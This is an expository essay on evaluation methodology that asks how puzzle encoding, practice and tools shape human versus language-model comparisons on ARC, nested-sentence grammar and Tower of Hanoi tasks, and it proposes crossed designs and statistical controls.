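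There is separate evidence that models know the ARC format. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used ARC's colour names for the digits unprompted. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation explains how a model could get so much practice even though the official test puzzles are secret. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that few of the secret ones would be new. The Foundation believes this has happened with the first two ARC sets, intentionally or not.

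The colour names are strong evidence that ARC material was in Gemini 3's training data, but much weaker evidence that this raised its score. A model could learn the colour code from a web page or software without practising on any puzzles. Thinking in colours might also improve its reasoning, because it would hide misleading numerical patterns.

Difficulty decoding the symbols could also explain GPT-5.2's results. Tokenisers often store common runs of punctuation, such as ## or //, as single tokens, so one token may cover several cells if there are no separators. Even if every symbol gets its own token, the symbols may still be hard to decode, because models see far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, and many of these symbols have special meanings in computer code. GPT-5.2 also had to write its answers in the symbols, and one wrong cell makes a whole answer wrong.

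It would take very few extra mistakes to produce a drop of this size. GPT-5.2 averaged 79.0 per cent with digits and 65.2 per cent with symbols on ARC-AGI-1, so it kept about 82.5 per cent of its successes. Suppose that an answer has 150 cells and that the symbols add a small chance of error, e, to each one independently:

(1 − e)¹⁵⁰ = 0.825, so e ≈ 0.0013

One extra mistake in about 780 cells would therefore be enough to explain the drop. Nobody has measured how often GPT-5.2 miscopies these symbols, so miscopying is only a possible explanation.

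With unfamiliar symbols, GPT-5.2 lost about 18 per cent of its successes on ARC-AGI-1 and 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. If the cause were practice with specific puzzles, one might expect a larger loss on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles have been public for much longer. But ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need more steps of reasoning, and a model might rely more on familiar habits when a problem is hard. The extra steps also leave more room for reading errors, so the difference between the two sets doesn't show whether the symbols test the handling of novelty or the ability to decode them.

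### Telling practice from decoding

A few additional tests could separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Model remembers particular puzzles | Model has habits tied to ARC's digit code | Symbols are hard to decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzles with the digits shuffled, so that 0 becomes 7, 1 becomes 4 and so on | Score probably falls | Score falls | Score stays the same |
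| Solve newly written puzzles in digits and in symbols | Same score in both | Lower score with symbols | Lower score with symbols |
| Copy grids and count cells in symbols | Few errors | Few errors | More errors than with digits |

Shuffling the digits is especially useful because it leaves tokenisation almost unchanged. The model still reads ordinary digits, but 0 no longer means an empty cell and 3 no longer means green. If GPT-5.2 lost 14 points from this change too, hard-to-read symbols could not be the reason. But a model can still sort shuffled digits by size, so if its score fell with symbols but not with shuffled digits, it might have lost its numerical shortcuts or had trouble decoding the symbols. Writing each cell as a colour word would help distinguish these explanations, because colour words are familiar but have no obvious order.

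Copying and counting tasks measure decoding more directly. The evaluator could ask the model to copy a grid, count the @ signs or name the symbol in the fourth row and seventh column, then compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the same tasks in digits. The test should use many grids as large as those in the puzzles, because a model that makes one error per 780 cells would copy most small grids perfectly but make about 19 errors across 100 grids of 150 cells. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out decoding problems, since a model that copies well may still misread a grid while working out a rule.

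Translation is harder to interpret. If GPT-5.2 translated the symbols back into the original digits, solved the puzzles from its translation and got 79 per cent again, that would show that it can read the symbols. But the translation would also bring back the familiar digits, along with any habits or shortcuts that depend on them. Translating the symbols into shuffled digits would avoid part of this problem, because the result would be easy to read without restoring the usual code.

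For letter-string puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet, an evaluator could print each letter's position beside it, as in x1, y2, l3. If the model then solved the puzzles, finding positions was probably the obstacle. If it still failed, it more likely had trouble finding or applying the rule. Human participants should get the numbered alphabet too, since it might also help them.

Results from one set of unfamiliar symbols also may not hold for another. The ten symbols that Beger and colleagues chose might be unusually awkward, so it would be better to repeat the test with several random sets. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) takes a step toward this by presenting number puzzles with the letters A to D as the unknown symbols in one version and random tokens in another. A difference in scores between the versions would suggest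 that the tokens affected performance, since the mathematics is the same.

New puzzles may also differ from existing ones in difficulty, which makes scores on the two hard to compare. Mondorf and colleagues gave eight models the original ConceptARC puzzles and new ones of their own, all written in digits. The models averaged 54 per cent on the originals and 31 per cent on the new puzzles. The gap may arise because the models were trained on the originals, which have been public since 2023, or because some of the new puzzles are harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver has to show the count as stripes laid over the grid, whereas the originals usually require a separate bar. Researchers would need to know how people do on both sets to separate the two causes.

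Repeated attempts can help distinguish a slip from a lack of understanding. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, had eight reasoning models try each of their sums in bases 7 and 10 up to 32 times. They found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many sums they got right at least once. A model that solves a long base-7 sum in 20 of 32 attempts evidently has a working method but sometimes makes mistakes, while one that fails every time may not have such a method. Repeated attempts are most informative for problems like long sums, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

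## Should people and models receive the same format or the one that suits each?

On the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 trails people by 67 points when both get pictures and leads them by 4 when o3 gets digits instead. Evaluators can call different comparisons fair because they mean different things by the word. One who wants identical input will report the first result, and one who gives each solver the format that suits it will report the second. A third might choose the format based on how o3 will be used, with pictures for a job that involves reading screens and digits for one that involves spreadsheets.

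| Position | What "fair" means | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same input for all | No solver gets information or help that another lacks | Who does better on this exact input? |
| Format that suits each | No solver fails because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability | Who has the ability? |
| Format of the intended use | The test resembles the work | Who would do this job better? |

### The same input for everyone

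The best argument for identical input is that it leaves the evaluator little discretion. Anyone can check that two solvers received the same file, which rules out the objection that one had an easier version. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that rigorous comparisons on the same task support accurate claims about how often algorithms succeed. School testing has long followed a similar principle. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) cites the traditional adage, "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure."

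The same format may be much harder for one solver to decode than for another. Models find pictures of ARC grids much harder to decode than people do, but giving both the grids as digits would probably put people at a disadvantage instead.

People and models given the same words may still differ in how much access they have to them while answering. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a study in which people had beaten language models at questions about short, confusing statements. One statement says that Franck was avoided by Lucy and Flavia, and the question is whether Franck avoided anyone. Goldberg and colleagues gave the questions to 120 people. The half who could reread the statement while answering got 85.2 per cent right, and the half who could not got 73.0 per cent. GPT-4 scored 81 per cent and Falcon-180B-Chat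 76, so people did better than both models only when they could reread, and worse than both when they could not.

Goldberg and colleagues consider the version that prevents rereading to be the more natural test of comprehension. But a language model can refer back to every word of the statement while it processes the question, so letting people reread gives them access more like the model's. Both versions use the same text, so requiring identical input doesn't settle which one an evaluator should use.

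### A format for each solver

Psychologists who study infants and animals have faced this problem for decades. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer, as though surprised. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses such cases to argue for "species-fair" tests of machines. A failure caused by clumsy hands or an awkward format is not evidence that a baby or a machine lacks the underlying competence.

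Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, all from research on image recognition:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it a dog, although people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers. The changes that still fooled them gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.
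- Give people machine limits. Some classifiers label a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
- Give each its own materials. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. But the patches came from experiments on people, and when Funke and colleagues used patches selected for a network, its accuracy collapsed too.

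Only the third method gives different solvers different inputs. Firestone recommends it when equal conditions are impossible or unhelpful, much as a psychologist might reward children with stickers and adults with money.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but remained at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had not learned it after a million. Firestone argues that format can't easily explain this, because the drawings were simple, both kinds of solver chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. (These were networks from 2018, so the result doesn't describe current models.)

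In the 2026 study *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 50 people played an interactive graphical game while language models played a text version with matching instructions. With extended reasoning, the models matched or beat people at inference, but not at sampling, where players gather evidence. A general handicap from text would probably have lowered both scores. However, this comparison can't rule out that the text version made only sampling harder.

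### What counts as an obstacle?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, propose that removing an extra demand from a test is fair only if the demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Their example comes from Hu and Frank, who wanted to know whether models follow the grammar of sentences like "Every child has studied." Asking a model which of two sentences is better English requires it to make a judgement about language and report it. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences avoids that demand and often gives better results. The demand is independent of the ability because a system could track grammar without being able to discuss it.

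Researchers readily point out that a model can succeed without competence, for example by memorising answers. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers routinely consider that a competent person might fail, but much less often consider this for models. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability.

The second condition is hard to apply in disputed cases. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as an extra demand in the letter-string puzzles with shuffled alphabets. Someone who thinks that finding positions is part of drawing the analogy would disagree, and no measurement of GPT-4 could settle the disagreement. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, warns that people can define the same competence differently, so an apparent disagreement about evidence may be about which abilities they value.

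Buckner also describes a bias he calls "anthropofabulation", judging other creatures against an exaggerated idea of human ability. In some comparisons, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance didn't depend on a caregiver's support. Readers of the ConceptARC comparison could easily make a similar mistake by forgetting that people had an editing tool and treating their score as a measure of reasoning alone.

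### Nested sentences, with and without practice

Instructions and practice can matter as much as the encoding itself. The clearest case involves sentences like this one:

```
The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red.
```

In a sentence that begins "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", even though "cabinets" is closer and "keys" comes first. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the correct verb in such sentences than to the wrong one, here "hold". The models were nearly perfect without the phrase about the cabinets. With it, they did worse than chance on the inner verb when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural, as in this example. People had done better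 than chance on the equivalent sentences in Italian, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in processing such structures.

The human results came from *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), in which 61 students at a university in Milan judged 540 sentences each over two sessions. They knew that some sentences contained errors and that they had to spot them. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). GPT-2 received no instructions, practice or feedback.

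Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, later gave models some preparation too and compared their results with those of people in the earlier experiments. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes the results. Lampinen tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test. The prompt with two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received, but the smaller model still did at least as well as people with it, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every type of sentence. Both models improved significantly with eight examples.

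This reversed the conclusion, but the conditions were not the only change, since Chinchilla is also newer and larger than GPT-2. The gain from increasing the number of examples from two to eight is better evidence that preparation matters, because the models stayed the same.

The examples may have taught Chinchilla the construction and not just the task, but practice and feedback could have done the same for people. A claim that people need no preparation would require testing people without any. The matching was also incomplete. The students saw one word at a time, each for a quarter of a second, and could not look back, while the models had access to the whole sentence up to the verb. That difference favours the models, so the result undermines the claim that people are better but doesn't establish that models have greater grammatical competence.

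Lampinen gave the models examples that differed from the preparation people had received in the earlier experiments but served the same purpose. Giving both identical input would have meant either testing people with no explanation or putting 40 practice sentences and feedback into the models' prompt. Either would be a reasonable experiment, but the first might mostly measure whether people guess what the experimenter wants.

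### The format of the job

Some comparisons are about practical performance rather than underlying ability. Buckner lists several reasons for comparing people with machines, including understanding the human mind, deciding the legal status of other agents and finding alternatives to human labour. An employer looking for an alternative to human labour has little use for a score obtained under ideal conditions. A firm that wants software to process scanned invoices should test it on scans and count a misread digit as an error, even if the arithmetic that follows is correct.

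Cognitive scientists have a related reason to prefer realistic tests. A theory that explains how people solve artificial puzzles may fail to explain much of what they do elsewhere. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that progress in AI gives their field an opportunity to study more natural materials, tasks and behaviour.

Testing a model for its intended use doesn't necessarily mean giving it the exam that people take for the same job. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* argues that medical licensing exams and IQ tests may be valid for people but rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems. A doctor who passes a written exam can presumably also do many things the exam leaves out, but a model with the same score may not be able to. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025)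 question more generally whether researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks made for people.

The main difficulty is that employers can often choose the format a model will work with. If the firm can ask its suppliers for data files, the software no longer has to read scans, and the relevant test becomes one in text. An employer will use whatever format the model handles best if conversion is cheap; otherwise, the comparison should include the cost of converting. A general-purpose model also has thousands of uses, so a result for invoices is weak evidence of how well it would read a circuit diagram.

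### Choosing a format after seeing the scores

"The format that suits each" leaves room for cherry-picking. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving any puzzle, whichever of ten formats it gets. An evaluator tries 100 puzzles in each format and reports the best score. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The highest of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. The evaluator would therefore report about 67.5 per cent, a gain of 7.5 points from luck. (The gain is smaller if the evaluator uses the same puzzles in every format, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together.)

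Choosing the format on one set of puzzles and reporting the score on another keeps a format that did well by chance from inflating the result. But some formats really are better for a given model, so a model tested with the best of ten still has an advantage over people given the first format the evaluator thought of. To make the comparison fairer, the evaluator could also try ten formats on pilot groups of people and use the best one for the main group. This takes more work with people than with models, because a person who has solved a puzzle in one format can't come to it fresh in another.

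People may not usually start at a disadvantage, however. Puzzle designers tend to keep puzzles that other people can solve in the chosen format, and Ullman's image patches were selected this way. Searching for a format that suits the model may partly make up for an earlier, unrecorded search for one that suits people.

A simpler safeguard is to fix the formats before anyone sees the scores. This prevents cherry-picking, but it may commit the evaluator to a format that one side reads badly. As a compromise, evaluators can search for suitable formats within limits set in advance: each side gets the same number of formats, the practice puzzles don't appear in the test, and nobody may adjust the conversion program for particular puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation sets a strict limit of this kind by not allowing specially built harnesses in its official tests.

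A format can stay within all of these limits and still do part of the reasoning for the solver. A program written in advance could list the objects in every ARC grid, or even solve the puzzles and write the answers underneath. So the evaluator also has to decide which steps the solver must do without help.

### Braille, reading aloud and calculators

People who design school tests make this decision whenever they adapt a test for a student with a disability. According to Tindal, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidelines in the United States, distinguish accommodations, which keep scores comparable, from modifications, which leave the test measuring only part of what it was meant to measure. The *Standards* also accept that changing the procedure for some people can make scores more comparable, because a feature that is harmless to most students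 may stop others from showing what they know.

Whether a change of format alters what a test measures depends on the purpose of the test. Putting an algebra problem into braille lets a blind student read it without changing the algebra. Reading the problem aloud does much the same for a student with dyslexia. But reading a passage aloud in a reading test removes the need to recognise written words. That is acceptable if the test is meant to measure only comprehension, but not if it is also meant to measure how well students read print.

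Researchers often check accommodations by looking for a "differential boost", which means that the change helps the students who need it more than it helps everyone else:

(target group with change − target group without) > (other students with change − other students without)

Suppose reading a test aloud raises the average score from 50 to 65 for students with dyslexia and from 70 to 73 for other students. Students with dyslexia gain 15 points and the others gain 3, so reading aloud qualifies as an accommodation. If both groups gained 15 points, reading aloud would look more like making the test easier. Testing for a solver-by-format interaction involves the same comparison, with people and models in place of the two groups of students.

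Results for real tests are mixed. In a study reported by Education Week (2014), reading aloud in the national reading assessment helped native English speakers without disabilities, but it helped students with disabilities and those learning English more. Jamal Abedi, a professor of education, took this as a sign that the accommodation was still valid. Samuels (2010), in *Special Education Report Roundup*, describes a study by Randall and Engelhard, who concluded that reading a reading test aloud may be valid for younger students with disabilities but may give older ones an unfair advantage. Studies of accommodations are also often small. In a review by NCEO, a US centre that studies the testing of students with disabilities, eight of 13 studies had fewer than 50 participants.

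A differential boost can also mislead. If the other students already average 97 out of 100, they can gain only 3 points on average, however helpful the change is. A change that removes the need for the skill being tested may also give the most help to students who lack that skill. In a test of mental arithmetic, calculators would help students who can't multiply far more than those who can, so they would produce a differential boost even though the test would no longer measure mental arithmetic.

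A large score gain is weak evidence that a test accommodation is valid. Buzick and Stone (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*, found that reading aloud raised the scores of students with disabilities by an average of 0.56 standard deviations in reading but only 0.13 in mathematics. The gain was larger in reading, where reading aloud is more likely to replace part of the skill being tested. A change that helps everyone may still be valid, because the original test may have been needlessly hard to read.

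ARC puzzles written as digits would almost certainly pass the same check, since digits greatly helped o3 on ConceptARC and would be unlikely to help people. But o3 also found many more unintended rules with digits. The digits made the grids easier to read and also offered numerical shortcuts, as a calculator does in an arithmetic test.

o3's shortcuts should be judged by how well they generalise, not by whether people would use them. Millière and Rathkopf argue for this standard and call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to mark a model down merely because people wouldn't use its method. The unintended rules were still worse by this standard, since they led to wrong grids far more often than the intended ones.

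## How can an evaluator control for format?

An evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance whether fairness means identical input or the format that suits each solver. People and models can each attempt the puzzles in both formats, which gives four scores where a simple comparison gives two. Researchers call this a crossed design. It costs more, but it shows how far a lead depends on the encoding. The whole procedure has seven steps:

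1. State the claim that the results should support.
2. List the encodings across which the claim should hold.
3. Check that a program can convert each encoding into the others and back without loss.
4. Plan to test people and models in every encoding.
5. Add control tasks that measure how well each solver reads the problem and writes the answer.
6. Fix the formats, prompts and scoring rules before any of the testing starts.
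7. Report the score for every combination of solver and encoding.

### From the claim to the encodings

The formats an evaluator needs to test depend on the claim. Digits are enough if the claim is only that a model solves ARC puzzles from digits better than people do. A claim that the model is better at finding abstract rules requires testing every kind of encoding that leaves the rules intact, which might include coloured squares, rows of digits, rows of digits with a shuffled colour code, and colour words.

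A program can check for lost information by turning each picture into digits, turning the digits back into a picture and comparing the result with the original, cell by cell. This would catch two similar colours that share a digit, or a drawing in which one object hides another.

Two versions of a task can require different amounts of work even if a program can convert one into the other and back without losing anything. For example, a program could add a list of objects to a grid and later remove it, but a solver given the list wouldn't have to identify the objects.

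### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 independent answers in each of the four cells of a crossed design. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Pictures (% correct) | Digits (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 40 |
| Model | 30 | 75 |

People lead by 50 points when both they and the model get pictures, but the model leads by 35 when both get digits. The usual ARC comparison gives each the format it does better with, pictures for people and digits for the model, and people lead by 5 points.

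The solver-by-format interaction is the difference between the two effects of format:

(80 − 40) − (30 − 75) = 40 + 45 = 85 points

Chance affects all four scores. A proportion p from n independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up, so the standard error of the interaction is:

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 100) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 points

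A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 67 to 103 points, so the format clearly affects people and the model differently.

The 5-point lead is much less certain. Its standard error is about 6 points, and its interval runs from about −7 to 17, so the model could be slightly ahead. The evaluator would need about 1,100 answers in each of those two cells to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 5-point lead. The same experiment can therefore show very clearly that format matters while providing almost no evidence about who does better under ideal conditions.

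Averaging over the two formats gives people a lead of 7.5 points, but this hides that people lead in one format and AI leads in the other.

### Shared puzzles and shared people

The standard error of 9 points assumes that the 100 answers in each cell have nothing to do with one another. In most experiments, each person solves several puzzles. If ten people solve ten puzzles each and one of them is in a hurry, ten answers suffer together. When two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 answers in a cell are only as informative as this many independent ones:

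100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

Answers to the same puzzle are related too, because many solvers are likely to fail a hard one. Using the same puzzles for both sides makes a comparison more precise, because neither side gets harder ones, but the result may then depend on which puzzles were used.

A mixed-effects model deals with both problems. It estimates the effects of solver and format while treating the puzzles and the participants as samples from larger populations. For the invented example, it could be:

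log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × solver + b₂ × format + b₃ × solver × format + item + participant

Here, p is the probability of a correct answer. The solver variable is 0 for a person and 1 for the model, and the format variable is 0 for pictures and 1 for digits. The item term accounts for differences in difficulty between puzzles, and the participant term accounts for differences in ability between people. Both terms vary around zero, and the software estimates how widely.

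The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and b₃ is the interaction. If we leave out the item and participant terms, using digits divides people's odds of success by 6, from 4 to 2/3, and multiplies the model's odds by 7, from 3/7 to 3. So b₃ is the logarithm of 6 × 7 = 42, or about 3.7.

An interaction can appear in odds but not in percentage points. Suppose digits lower people's score from 95 to 90 per cent and a model's from 55 to 50. Each loses 5 points, so there is no interaction in points. But people's odds of a correct answer fall by more than half, from 19 to 9, while the model's fall by less than a fifth. The evaluator should choose one scale for the main analysis in advance and publish the percentages as well.

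Repeated runs of one model show how much its answers vary, but not how another model would perform, so they can't be treated like different participants. To support a claim about language models in general, an evaluator needs to test several models and include a term for each in the analysis. A fuller analysis would also let the effect of format differ between puzzles, because serialisation may hinder reasoning about columns more than reasoning about colours.

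### Practice, time and tools

To keep practice on one version of a puzzle from helping with the other, the evaluator can split the puzzles into two sets, A and B, and the people into four groups:

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A as pictures | Set B as digits |
| 2 | Set B as digits | Set A as pictures |
| 3 | Set A as digits | Set B as pictures |
| 4 | Set B as pictures | Set A as digits |

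No participant sees the same puzzle twice, each puzzle set appears in both formats, and each format comes first equally often. People may still learn more from starting with pictures than from starting with digits. The evaluator can check for this by analysing only the first half of each session, though this leaves out half the data.

Models often get no chance to learn during a test. Beger and colleagues gave the models each ConceptARC task in a separate request, so the models had no memory of earlier ones. A person who works through a series of puzzles, however, can pick up the designer's style. To give both the same chance to learn, the evaluator could keep earlier puzzles in the model's prompt or score only the first puzzle each person attempts.

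There is no fixed rate for converting a person's minutes into a model's tokens, so it is more useful to test people at several time limits and models at several token limits, and see where each side's score levels off.

An evaluator also needs to control for tools, because a tool's effect can depend on the format. On ConceptARC, access to Python raised o3's score by 24 points when the puzzles were given as pictures and lowered it slightly when they were given as digits. An evaluator who allowed Python only with pictures could not separate the effect of Python from the effect of the format. Ideally, people and models would both attempt each format with and without tools, which for people might mean pencil and paper.

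### Sampling many formats

A picture may be drawn with or without grid lines, and digits may be separated by commas, spaces or nothing. If the evaluator tests only one version of each, the result may depend on which versions they chose.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) measured a similar problem with the wording of instructions. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using well over a hundred wordings for most tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one wording and ninth with another. On a task about rhymes, a small Falcon model scored 74 per cent with its best wording but averaged 17 per cent across wordings.

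Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a summary to suit the purpose. A developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product can use the best score, after confirming it on new questions. The average is better for judging how well a model copes with whatever wording it meets. For a product that needs both, they propose:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

The Falcon model's combined score on the rhyming task is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

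Some of this instability may come from scoring, because Mizrahi and colleagues counted many answers as correct only if they matched the expected text exactly. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of four open models agreed across prompt templates, where 1 means the same order every time. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, agreement rose from 0.30 with standard automatic scoring to 0.92 when another model judged the answers. On the harder GPQA Diamond, it rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50. For mathematics problems, a judging model wasn't necessary, because a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings.

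Testing every format on every puzzle is expensive. With 100 formats and 500 puzzles, it would take 50,000 answers per model. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a cheaper method called PromptEval. It might collect only 1,000 of those answers, spread evenly so that each format gets ten puzzles and each puzzle appears in two formats. It then estimates how easy each format is and how hard each puzzle is, and predicts the missing answers from the difference:

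P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ease of format − difficulty of puzzle))

PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of scores across 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using the same amount of computation as two ordinary runs. The evaluator can then report the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

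The formula assumes that a format that helps with one puzzle helps with them all. That is reasonable for small changes of wording, which Polo and colleagues tested, but riskier for changes of encoding. Unbroken strings of digits might hardly affect a puzzle about counting but make one about symmetry much harder. An evaluator could check the assumption by testing a few formats on every puzzle and comparing the results with the formula's predictions.

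The same way of assigning puzzles works for people. Each participant can solve a few puzzles in randomly chosen formats, so the group can cover far more formats than any one person would tolerate.

### When people can't take one version

Some versions are unreasonable to give people. Few volunteers would play a whole ARC-AGI-3 game from grids of numbers, for example.

An empty cell limits the claim, but the other three still carry information. Suppose that nobody had tested people on digits in the invented example, and call their unknown score x. The interaction would be:

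(80 − x) − (30 − 75) = 125 − x

Since x must be between 0 and 100, the interaction is between 25 and 125 points. Sampling error aside, the evaluator can conclude that switching to digits helps the model more than it would help people. If people do no better with digits than with pictures, the interaction is at least 45 points. But the evaluator can't tell from the three scores whether people or the model would score higher on digits.

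When an evaluator can't test people on full-sized puzzles in both formats, a smaller version of the test can often be used instead. People could solve puzzles with grids of up to 6 × 6 cells, shown both as colours and as digits, and the evaluator could limit the claim about digits to puzzles of that size. The evaluator could also use a format between the two, such as digits in neat rows with each digit in its own colour.

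If the empty cell is for a model, the evaluator should run the test rather than ask the model how it would do. Javadov and colleagues found that the models they tested were bad at predicting such effects, and that supplying the missing text changed up to 82 per cent of one model's IsoBench answers.

### Can the solver read the puzzle and write the answer?

A low score in one condition could come from misreading the problem, failing to solve it or garbling the answer. Control tasks help to separate these causes. Copying and counting tasks test reading, as they do for unfamiliar symbols. The evaluator can test writing by explaining the rule in plain words and asking for the finished grid in the required form. People should do the same tasks with the editing tool they will use in the main test.

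The puzzles that a model copies correctly may have smaller grids and simpler rules than the rest, so an evaluator should compare its scores on pictures and digits for those same puzzles. In the invented example, suppose the model copies 40 of the 100 pictured puzzles without a mistake and solves 28 of those 40, or 70 per cent. If it solves 36 of the same 40 as digits, or 90 per cent, its score is still 20 points lower on pictures, even though it can copy them perfectly. Comparing the 70 per cent with its overall digit score of 75 per cent could wrongly suggest that misreading explains nearly the whole gap between the formats.

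Lau and colleagues found that models did worse with images of text than with their own transcriptions of those images. A written description can also serve as a reading aid, as in the two-stage method for ARC puzzles, as long as it doesn't hint at the rule.

### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

Controlling for the demands of writing out an answer matters most when answers are long, as a dispute in 2025 showed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to list every move, writing `[1, 0, 2]` for moving disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Accuracy fell sharply at around seven or eight disks and soon reached zero, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues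 concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with typing. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
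| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so a complete answer for 13 or more disks wouldn't fit. Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and they did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm statistical result.

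The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes stop early by choice, and cites a reply in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255. They also removed towers of more than 12 disks in that version.

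In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) shortened the replies by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. The model still had trouble from about eight disks, so the length of a single reply wasn't the only obstacle. When two copies of the model worked together in dialogue, they had trouble from only four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

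Small slips could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of a perfect answer is 0.99³¹, or 73 per cent, with five disks and 0.99²⁵⁵, or 8 per cent, with eight. The score would collapse even though the model reasoned equally well about every move. Asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't prevent this, because all 255 still have to be right. (A constant error rate doesn't fit everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.)

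Shojaee and colleagues also ran something close to a writing control. They put the full method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers fairly describe this as a weakness in following logical steps. But if a model fails even when given the method, its failure without the method is poor evidence that it couldn't work out what to do.

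Lawsen's version has the opposite problem, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common online and a model could have recalled one without much reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar argument against letting models use code, which they compare to letting students use software in an exam on integrating by hand.

The three response formats measure different things. A full list of moves measures accurate execution over many steps, and a program measures knowledge of the method. Asking for the next move from an arbitrary legal position measures planning while requiring almost no writing. An evaluator making a claim about planning should include the next-move task and give people the same three tasks. Shojaee and colleagues tested only models, and people might also make mistakes if they had to write out 255 moves with no disks to look at.

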